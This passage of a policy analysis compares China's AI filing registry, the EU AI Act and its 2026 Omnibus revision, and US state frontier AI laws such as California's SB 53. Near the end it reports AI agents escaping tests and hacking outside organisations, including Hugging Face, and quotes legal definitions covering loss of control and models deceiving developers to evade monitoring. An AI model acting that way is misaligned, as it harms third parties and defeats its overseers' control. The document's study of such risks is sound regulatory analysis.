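At first, filing only created a record, and a company could already be operating when it filed. The deep synthesis rule then extended the filing duty to firms that supply the technology behind another company's service. The generative AI rule of 2023 did not formally change the procedure, but officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, which in practice made registration close to a licence.

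In October 2023 a standards body proposed tests that a model would have to pass before filing. Less than four per cent of each training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 per cent of the model's answers to sensitive questions, such as those about politics or race, had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many of these questions a model could refuse, so a developer could not pass by making the model refuse them all.

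China now has two routes for generative AI. A company with its own model needs a full filing with the CAC. *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026), written for foreign companies, describes a lighter registration for products that call a model somebody else has filed. Local offices handle most of these registrations and normally do not repeat the review of the model's training.

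In the dispute over reporting duties, Casper and colleagues relied on the need for legislators' consent as a safeguard against stricter controls, but Chinese officials tightened the registry through their own practice and never needed that consent. Supporters of small steps can take this as proof that a modest tool can grow when a need appears, while companies elsewhere can just as fairly take it as a warning that a reporting form may turn into a stricter control.

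### Whether officials became more capable

Sheehan's direct evidence that officials' know-how is growing comes from their early meetings with companies. When CAC staff met ByteDance, Toutiao's owner, to discuss its filings, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details", and the company's representatives had to explain the algorithms with metaphors and simplified language. Sheehan calls such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials meet the important people in the industry and learn what they themselves do not know, so they can train or hire.

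This is a plausible account of how learning starts, but it is only evidence of how little the officials knew at the beginning. To show that they improved, someone would have to observe later meetings and find that the officials asked better questions.

The speed of rule-making is somewhat stronger evidence. Officials took about five years to go from the first attacks on Toutiao to a finished rule, and nearly four to go from the viral face-swap to the deep synthesis rule. After ChatGPT, they took less than eight months. However, COVID-19 had slowed the earlier work, and ChatGPT attracted far more attention than any face-swapping app. The new rule also covered almost the same applications as the old one, so much of the drafting was already done. That last explanation partly supports the strategy, because one purpose of an early step is to give officials a text to revise later.

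Shi Lin, of a government think tank, also carried experience from one problem to the next. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to set up a technical committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which Shi headed. The committee ran workshops with companies, collected examples of deepfake software and drafted technical requirements. In 2023 Shi went on to lead a new committee on AI safety and security. But the first committee did its work two years before the recommendation rule existed, which supports the case for building capacity first and legislating later. The first committee's role also suggests that much of the expertise is outside the regulator. Sheehan describes the CAC's technical knowledge as limited and says it may consult more than a hundred experts on a single rule.

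By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing procedure and 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives 1,112 and 731 for the end of August, and Sabio gives 988 and 598 for the end of June. Full filings therefore grew by 124 in July and August and by 133 in the next two months, while lighter registrations grew by 133 and then by 224. Local offices are taking on most of the extra work. Shanghai's list had reached 211 services by early August, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services, taking total to 211* (2026).

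These numbers show that the government can run a large administrative process and extend it across the country. They are weak evidence of technical skill, since the total would also rise if officials checked less carefully. ABC Color cautions that the totals are not counts of models or companies. The CAC's notice does not give the number of applicants who failed, the length of each review or the number of people who did the work.

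Enforcement has also grown. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against the misuse of AI, starting with unfiled models. Mondaq reports that by June 2025 platforms working under Shanghai's internet office had removed more than 820,000 items, acted against over 1,400 accounts and taken down some 2,700 AI agents. Filing probably helped by giving officials a simple way to identify illegal products. But the CAC already had much of its enforcement power before the rules existed. It blocked downloads of Toutiao in 2018, more than three years before it had any rule on algorithms.

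China has clearly gained tools, records and routines. It is reasonable to infer that its officials have also become more technically competent, but Sheehan's early evidence cannot establish this. Staff numbers or the results of filing reviews would test it much better than a count of filings.

### The national law that did not arrive

Sheehan expected the separate rules to lead to a broad national law. China's internet regulation had developed that way. Ministries issued narrow regulations through the 2000s and early 2010s, and the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 built on them. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would start preparing a draft AI law. Sheehan thought a draft could appear in late 2023 or 2024 and then undergo another six to eighteen months of revision.

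That did not happen. In its March 2026 annual report, the legislature promised only further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026). The State Council's plan for 2026 mentioned speeding up comprehensive AI legislation, but National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) lists the 14 draft laws the Council intended to submit, and none is about AI. On 3 November a planning official again promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" law, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted the next day that China still had no unified national AI law. Later that week the legislature ratified an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), but this is an international commitment, not the domestic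 law Sheehan had in mind.

Legislators did take a smaller step in October 2025, when they added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law. The clause supports AI research and calls for better ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety oversight.

Some Chinese scholars see no problem in the delay. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) introduces an interview with two of them, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin. The argument, which also appears in Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation*, is that China should first gain experience from targeted rules, court cases and local trials, then pass a national law once conditions are right. But it includes a proposal to move algorithm registration into higher-level legislation, to give it more authority and make it easier to enforce.

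The delay could mean that the small rules work well enough to make a large one unnecessary, or that they removed the pressure to write one. Ministries may also disagree, or leaders may fear slowing the industry. The official statements do not establish which explanation is right, but they do show that a series of successful small steps need not lead to the larger one that its supporters expect, even in a country where the executive faces little organised opposition.

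### What has become hard to change

Chinese regulators can change the details of AI rules quite easily. The CAC replaced its 2019 rule on online video, supplemented the deep synthesis rule within months and softened its draft on generative AI. Sheehan thinks officials often do this deliberately, issuing a rule quickly, seeing which parts work and then issuing another. This burdens companies, which have to follow several overlapping rules.

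The purpose of the rules has changed much less. Control of information shaped the first rule and still shapes the rest. Even the 2026 rule on companion services, which mainly addresses emotional harm, bans content that damages national honour or incites people to subvert the state, China Daily reported. In September 2025 a standards committee published a guide on responding to failures of generative AI. Mondaq's examples of failures serious enough to report immediately are grave violations of "core socialist values" and large data leaks. Police have also used their powers to control information. People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* mentions a man they detained for using AI to invent a story that two officials had been punished.

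The strategy's supporters should worry about this, even though the Party does not consider the priority a mistake and it is therefore not lock-in in the strict sense. Every filing gives officials more practice at judging content, and companies hire more people to satisfy them. These are examples of Pierson's learning effects and set-up costs, and both favour the original purpose, whatever new dangers appear.

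The CAC has kept its leading role too. In 2023 Sheehan doubted that it could do so once AI policy moved beyond online content, the agency's speciality. Three years later it issued the companion rule with four partner agencies, still in charge of a subject that involves psychology as much as the internet. But it does not control all AI policy. The industry ministry and other agencies published draft rules on the ethical review of AI research in August 2025, and the government issued a final version in March 2026.

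Repeated filing is the clearest practical burden. Some companies had to complete more than five filings for a single app because each algorithm counted separately. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to extend its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The companion rule adds to the burden because, as Latham & Watkins points out, it supplements the older duties without replacing any of them. Singer and Sheehan (2026) had already warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could bring significant new compliance burdens. However, the lighter route for products built on a filed model spares many companies a full review. Officials can evidently reduce duplication when it becomes inconvenient enough, but they still require companies to file each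 algorithm or service individually.

### Whether these tools would help with severe risks

Chinese concern about severe AI risks has grown since the first rules. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that AI safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities, though it was still tied up with geopolitical competition and the drive for technological progress. A September 2025 national framework listed loss of control over AI as one of many risks.

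Parts of the registry would help against such dangers. The government knows who provides the main public AI services, what data they say they used and whom to contact. Most importantly, it can delay a public release, which many governments with stricter-sounding principles cannot do. If a test showed that a model could help someone attack a power grid, Chinese officials would already have a procedure for stopping its launch.

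They would need a different test, though. The 2023 draft standard measured whether answers were acceptable. A pass mark of 90 per cent is sensible for offensive or politically unwelcome replies, where one failure does little damage, but would be useless for a model that gave instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten. Testing for such abilities also requires expertise in biology and security, which years of reviewing political content do not provide.

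Filing depends on a service's influence over public opinion, so a developer might never have to file a very powerful model that it uses only inside its own laboratory. Some of the worst accidents with advanced AI could happen during this internal use. The quality of the self-assessment also depends on the company that writes it.

The draft rules on research ethics address the problem more directly. They proposed a second review by outside experts for certain projects, including work on highly autonomous decision-making systems. They apply before a product exists, and they grew out of general research ethics rules on which the registry had little influence. If China develops strong oversight of frontier models, part of it may therefore come from this separate line of policy rather than from the sequence that began with Toutiao.

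### Proposals to copy the sequence

Zhang, a Beijing law professor who has taken part in China's policy debates, recommends the "small, fast and targeted" approach as a reference for other countries. Under this approach, regulators act when a concrete problem appears, focus on how people use the technology, and build each rule on the last. Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, similarly argues in People's Daily Online that trying to write perfect rules early is unrealistic and may stifle the technology.

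This is a good defence of incremental regulation in general, but it fits poorly with the argument that such regulation prepares governments for larger risks. Zhang considers it a strength that the Chinese rules respond to observable risks rather than hypothetical future ones. A government that waits for a visible problem before each step will handle deepfakes and companion apps reasonably well. But if a severe danger comes without a smaller warning first, it will have only the general capacity that its earlier rules happened to build.

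The most specific proposal to copy the order of China's AI rules comes from the researcher Timcke, writing about South Africa in Business Day. He argues that the EU wrote its law for a regulatory capacity South Africa does not have. He would begin with synthetic media, because deepfakes could disrupt the next election, and then regulate algorithms that decide on credit and employment. He thinks each Chinese rule was narrow enough to enforce and built staff skills that could carry over to the next. The claim that the rules were narrow enough to enforce is well supported. But his only evidence that they built such skills is the sequence itself, and South Africa would be spending scarce money on that assumption. It could get some evidence by hiring a few technical staff and recording what they can do before and after the first rule.

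Others want to borrow a single rule from China. An article in Just Security argues that the United States should treat emotional dependence on AI as a risk for people of all ages, ideally through federal law. State laws have focused on children and suicide prevention. Present harm alone could justify this proposal, without any claim about future capacity.

The Chinese method also relies on institutions that many countries lack or would not want. The CAC turned its draft on recommendation algorithms into a binding rule in about four months, and its draft on companion services in less, because neither needed a vote in the legislature. Where parliament must approve each rule, a sequence of five rules could take decades. Companies have learned that they can lose their business if they defy the Party, so a vague instruction may work in China when it would not elsewhere.

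Sheehan also points out that the Chinese rules give citizens real protection from companies but none from the state, and that the registry lets officials see far more than the public can. A registry can also help residents check on their government. During the drafting, one of the CAC's advisers pointed to a New York City directory describing algorithms that the city's own agencies use.

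## The European Union's AI Act, revised as it took effect

Unlike China, the European Union (EU) wrote one law for AI in every industry, gave companies and authorities several years to prepare, and expected to correct the law's faults as they appeared. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were to begin in stages until August 2027. But in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the largest group of duties.

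A government that can pass a broad law first and learn while it takes effect has less need for a long series of small rules. The Act also has a chapter on the most capable AI models, so it bears more directly on severe risks than the Chinese registry does.

### How the Act sorts AI

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces many of them, proposed the Act in 2021. Gikay (2024), in *Risks, innovation, and adaptability in the UK’s incrementalism*, counts three risk categories in the version legislators adopted. The Act prohibits a short list of practices, such as certain kinds of psychological manipulation, and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. For a third group, which includes chatbots, companies mainly have to tell people they are dealing with AI.

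The Act treats a system as high-risk if it appears on a list with eight headings, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, or if it is part of a product, such as a lift or a toy, that already needs an outside safety check under older EU law. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that it conforms to the Act before selling it. Gikay cites an industry estimate that complying costs €193,000 to €330,000, including the conformity assessment and a quality management system.

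He traces this structure to the older product laws. The drafters wanted to disturb those laws as little as possible, so they adopted the same logic and then added the list for software that those laws did not cover. One of the Act's central distinctions comes from rules for machines and lifts, although the Act looks like a fresh start. Stix's point that governments under pressure fall back on existing legal texts therefore applies to comprehensive laws as well as small ones.

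Models like the one behind ChatGPT have no single intended use, so they fall under the chapter that negotiators added midway. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must now document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Commission identifies partly by a compute threshold, must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The 2021 draft would have given officials practice regulating recruitment software and medical devices, but little practice with these larger risks.

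### The parts designed for revision

The Commission can add or remove a high-risk use, or adjust the compute threshold, through delegated acts. These take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, in which national governments vote, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months. Gikay doubts that this power is enough. A new high-risk use must fall under one of the eight existing headings, so the Commission cannot add an area that the drafters overlooked. It may also act late or lack the political will to act.

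Under Article 112 the Commission must review the high-risk list and the prohibited practices every year, and report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. However, it cannot change the prohibitions by delegated act. This limited its response when apps that turn ordinary photographs into nude images became common. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of Elon Musk's social network X, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from its AI tool Grok appeared there, but it had to use the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms. The Omnibus then added a ban on AI systems that produce such material. The ban applies from December 2026, eleven months after the investigation opened, which is fairly quick for EU legislation.

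The Code of Practice for general-purpose models is easier to revise. Published in July 2025, it gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta signed nothing, but both must still obey the Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that officials now expect providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way. In practice, the Code has become a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. Something similar happened to China's registry, but the change was milder in Europe because the underlying duties were already law.

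Regulatory sandboxes are supervised trials in which a company develops or tests a product under a plan agreed with officials. In principle they suit the preparatory strategy well, because officials see how a system works before anyone sells it. But the Omnibus gives member states until 2 August 2027 to have at least one running, alone or with other countries. The first high-risk duties apply only four months later, so officials in a country that waits for the deadline will have little time to use what they learn. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may also open an EU-wide sandbox, with priority for smaller companies. Helping start-ups is sensible, but the sandbox will probably teach officials more about ordinary products than about the largest models.

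### What the Omnibus changed

The EU made the largest revision so far, the Omnibus, through ordinary legislation rather than any of these devices. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2025 | Unchanged, with a new ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material from December 2026 |
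| General-purpose models | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels on AI-generated content | August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2026 for those already on sale |
| High-risk uses on the list | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up supervisory authorities and the system of bodies that check products. Technical standards turn a general duty, such as accuracy, into something an engineer can test, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. Without one, each company has to work out for itself what the duty requires.

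A smaller first law, such as one covering only recruitment software, might have shown how slow standard-setting is with much less disruption. But without a firm date for the whole law, standards bodies and national governments might have started even later. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger.

The Omnibus also relaxed several duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. A narrower definition of a "safety component" keeps AI that only adds convenience out of the high-risk category, unless its failure would endanger someone. AI in machinery will mostly fall under machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.

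Whether the changes reflect learning or deregulation depends partly on whose experience informed them. Legislators present them as a response to experience with the parts of the Act already in force, and say that the level of protection stays the same. National Law Review similarly warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause in regulation. But much of the experience behind the Omnibus concerns cost and inconvenience, which companies reported in consultations. Nobody had yet applied the high-risk rules, so legislators had no evidence of how well the rules protect job applicants or patients, and could not have learned whether the duties were stricter than that protection requires.

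The postponement will also have a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties apply to a system already on sale only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that a single unit lawfully on the market before the deadline exempts later units of the same model. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it did not significantly change the design. The exemption is limited, because most software changes often and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

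Not all of the changes amount to deregulation. Besides adding the new ban, the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of very large online platforms. Overall, legislators loosened the duties on many companies while strengthening the central regulator. The stronger regulator may matter more for the preparatory strategy, because the developers of the most capable models now mostly answer to one office with broad powers.

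### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order corrections. As Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), it can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the AI systems that the Omnibus placed under the Office's supervision, officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover.

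The Office has several ways to get information that companies might not volunteer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where engineers and other insiders can anonymously report a danger and answer follow-up questions. Another channel lets companies that build products on someone else's model report its provider if they suspect it of breaking the rules. These companies may notice missing safety documentation well before an official does, and they have a commercial reason to complain.

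Its expertise is harder to judge. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Omnibus instructs the Commission to provide enough permanent employees with technical knowledge, but it sets no number and leaves funding to the usual budget process. The workload could easily grow faster than the staff, as with the American vulnerability database.

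The Office first used its new powers within a month. Mätzler dates the first requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In one set, the Office asked model providers about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about compliance.

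It is less clear how far these requests bound the companies. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, and Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents from model providers. But Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine if it sends a misleading answer. In either case, the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

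Mätzler, whose law firm represents model providers, recalls that supervision was very cooperative before August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for a year by then, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. This period came closer to the preparatory strategy than anything else under the Act. Officials dealt with companies before having the power to punish them, and about three weeks after gaining that power, they could identify more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary. But compiling such a list takes more persistence than technical skill. Judging whether a developer has properly assessed the risk of losing control over a model is much harder, and the requests alone do not show that officials can do it.

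The first difficult case came quickly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Office wrote to both companies after their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. The Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Its requests covered the same subjects as the first August set, so they were probably part of it. This supports the argument that some evidence stays inside companies until a government demands it.

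But legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. China's filing system has a similar gap for models used only inside a laboratory.

In mid-October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it was ready to take "all necessary steps", which suggests that orders and fines were still to come. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that had called for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces American pressure to show restraint. After it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened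 retaliation. Such pressure can make a regulator hesitate to act even when it has legal authority and competent staff.

### Gikay's case for the British method

Gikay argues that Britain's incremental approach adapts better than the AI Act. The British government asked existing regulators to apply five common principles, such as fairness and transparency, within their own industries. A financial regulator would deal with AI in lending and a medical regulator with AI in hospitals, each using laws it already enforced. Officials would tighten or loosen the rules as evidence of harm appeared. If one regulator chose a misguided policy, it would affect only that regulator's industry, and other regulators could avoid the same mistake.

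Gikay objects that the EU's fixed list catches some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. A delivery robot falls under different product laws depending on whether it has a seat, how many wheels it has and how fast it goes. None of these features shows whether it operates in a closed warehouse or on a busy street, which matters far more for safety. Software that predicts migration towards a border is not on the high-risk list, although governments could use it to turn people away. He also cites a study of 100 AI systems in which 40 per cent could not be clearly classified as high-risk or not.

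He would replace the list with the general principle that an AI use is high-risk if it is likely to harm the public interest. The law could add examples, regulators could issue guidance, and courts would settle disputes. This would cover unforeseen uses better than the list's eight headings do, but it would leave companies less certain of their duties, and a start-up might wait years for a court to decide its case.

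His best evidence comes from police use of facial recognition. An independent review of six deployments in London between 2016 and 2019 found a success rate of only 19 per cent. Yet according to Gikay, by the end of 2023 British police had not wrongly arrested anyone the technology misidentified, because officers checked each alert before acting on it. A ban based on the error rate alone would have ignored that safeguard. This is a good argument for testing technologies whose mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to correct, but, like Zhang's preference for observable risks, it is much less useful for severe dangers.

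Gikay also predicted that the EU would find its law difficult to change, partly because reform would look like admitting that a celebrated achievement had failed. But legislators passed the Omnibus in about eight months, amending the Act within two years of its entry into force. They also removed part of the problem in his robot example, because a robot that counts as machinery will now face AI requirements through machinery law. As in China, officials have readily revised the details but kept the basic design, which in the EU includes the eight headings and the reliance on product categories. Gikay's prediction was therefore wrong about the Act as a whole but may still prove right about its structure.

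The main reply to Gikay is that Britain's flexible plan had very little legal force, and he accepts much of this. The government's policy initially let regulators decide whether to apply the five principles, which he thought took flexibility too far. He wanted Parliament to impose a duty on regulators and create an authority to monitor them. Two years later neither existed. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called the British legal framework "patchy and confused", according to Mondaq, and the government had not published a consultation on the AI bill it had hinted at. That summer Anthropic chose not to submit a new model to Britain's testing institute before release, and British law did not require it to.

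Gikay's comparison also leaves out the part of the Act that matters most here, the chapter on general-purpose models. He says these models raise too many separate issues for him to treat in detail. Most of his criticism concerns the high-risk list, which has little to do with cyberattacks or loss of control. The chapter on general-purpose models is much narrower. It covers a limited number of companies, it began with documentation and voluntary commitments, and officials had a year of cooperation before they could impose fines. If legislators had passed this chapter alone, most people would call it an incremental step.

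Britain could therefore have adopted something like this chapter without copying the rest of the Act. A short statute could have let one office demand safety documents from the largest developers and test their models, while existing regulators kept handling lending, policing and medicine as Gikay proposed. The EU's experience also suggests a reason to pass such a statute separately. The Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on time, while its high-risk duties had to wait for standards bodies and national authorities that were not ready.

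## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California has tried something close to that separate statute. Its legislature passed two bills aimed only at developers of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one in 2024 and signed the lighter one in 2025. In 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems, he asked for much of what he had vetoed. Readers can compare the two bills to see which powers California had when the incidents happened and which it had given up by starting small.

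### The bill Newsom vetoed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), written by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that required more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check. An independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year from 2026. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly grave harm. It would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to assess whether a customer planned to train a covered model, and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

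In Casper and colleagues' terms, the release ban was a substantive rule, while most of the other duties were process rules.

Newsom (2024), in his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected to using size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security while holding large models to strict standards even for their most basic functions. He wanted a law based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with this reasoning in *California’s AI Contradiction* and treats SB 1047 as a "maximalist" approach.

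Newsom then asked a group of experts for that evidence. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the work on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and the government obtains enough information to check their claims. The group did not endorse a particular bill, but it reported that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown in the few months since its draft.

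In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Mehta Stein and Harris (2025) compared the exercise to the delaying tactics of tobacco companies. The report came out more than halfway through the legislative session and had no substantive discussion of liability, so they expected any serious liability bill to stall until at least 2026. Their complaint is fair on liability, but the report quickly led to legislation on transparency. About three weeks after it was published, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had used the report's recommendations to expand a smaller bill, SB 53.

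### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the figure of 10^26 operations and divides developers above it into two groups. Every "frontier developer" has to:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses and any restrictions on them
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger
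- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- refrain from punishing safety staff who warn the authorities about a serious danger.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. For each new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

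They also have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months, though they can propose a different schedule. California went further here than China or the EU, even though their rules are much heavier, because neither China's filing system nor the EU's definition of a general-purpose model deals well with AI used only inside the company that developed it. Each company still decides how to make its assessment.

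The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hid an incident would break the law without facing this fine.

SB 53 has an unusually full set of review clauses, which are provisions for reassessing a rule on a schedule. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year, and the attorney general must do the same for warnings from employees. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. Legislators evidently regarded SB 53 as a first step, since they wrote into it that smaller companies' models might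 become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

To get this law, its supporters gave up the audits, the shutdown requirement, the release ban, the checks on cloud customers and the new board. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators also weakened a duty to report hacking incidents during the 2025 session. Wiener's July version protected whistleblowers who were contractors as well as employees, but the final law protects only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

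SB 53 calls for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but this provision takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The San Francisco Public Press found that the bill kept stiffer fines than California's law and, unlike that law, covered models derived from the most advanced ones. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that two large states with similar laws would be better able to resist a federal attempt to override them.

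Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. According to her announcement, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds annual audits from 2028, an element California had dropped.

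New York and Illinois each copied the general design of California's law and strengthened part of it, but neither could have drawn on results from California. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act before California's SB 53 took effect, and Illinois acted before the first annual summary of incidents was due. The similarity of the laws shows that a modest statute can spread fast, but this is poor evidence that the statute works. The spread also makes any mistake that all three states now share harder to correct.

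### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can pre-empt state laws by passing a federal law that replaces or bars them. In 2025 a proposal before Congress would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. In a letter announced in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, arguing that states could respond more quickly to a changing technology.

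President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The California governor's office warned in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the order threatened the state's rules on frontier models, child safety and deepfakes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but the federal government can use it to sue states or withhold money from them. In November 2026 there were still no federal rules to replace the state ones.

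Companies reasonably object to 50 sets of state AI rules. *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53* reports that OpenAI asked Newsom in 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they met federal or European standards. The final law partly accommodates this request. If the Office of Emergency Services decides that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, a company can follow the federal rule instead. SB 53 also bars California cities from regulating catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

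If Congress adopted SB 53's rules nationally and barred states from going further, a law meant as a first step would become the most that any state could require. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law falls far short of what the public needs against catastrophic risks. Pierson's point about politics applies here, because reformers would need a majority in Congress to change rules that a single state legislature can now amend.

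### What happened in the first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its definition of a critical safety incident soon became a problem. The law lists four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
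3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth category covers near misses, events that caused no accident but easily could have. No deaths or injuries were reported when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI had a clear duty to report the attack only if its agents had also deceived the company in the way that category describes. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that advocates of tighter regulation wanted a lower threshold so that the law would cover such hacks.

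SB 1047 set a lower threshold for reporting, defining an incident as anything that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The reporting deadline was 72 hours, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. OpenAI might still have argued that the risk of mass casualties had not increased, but it would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the incident.

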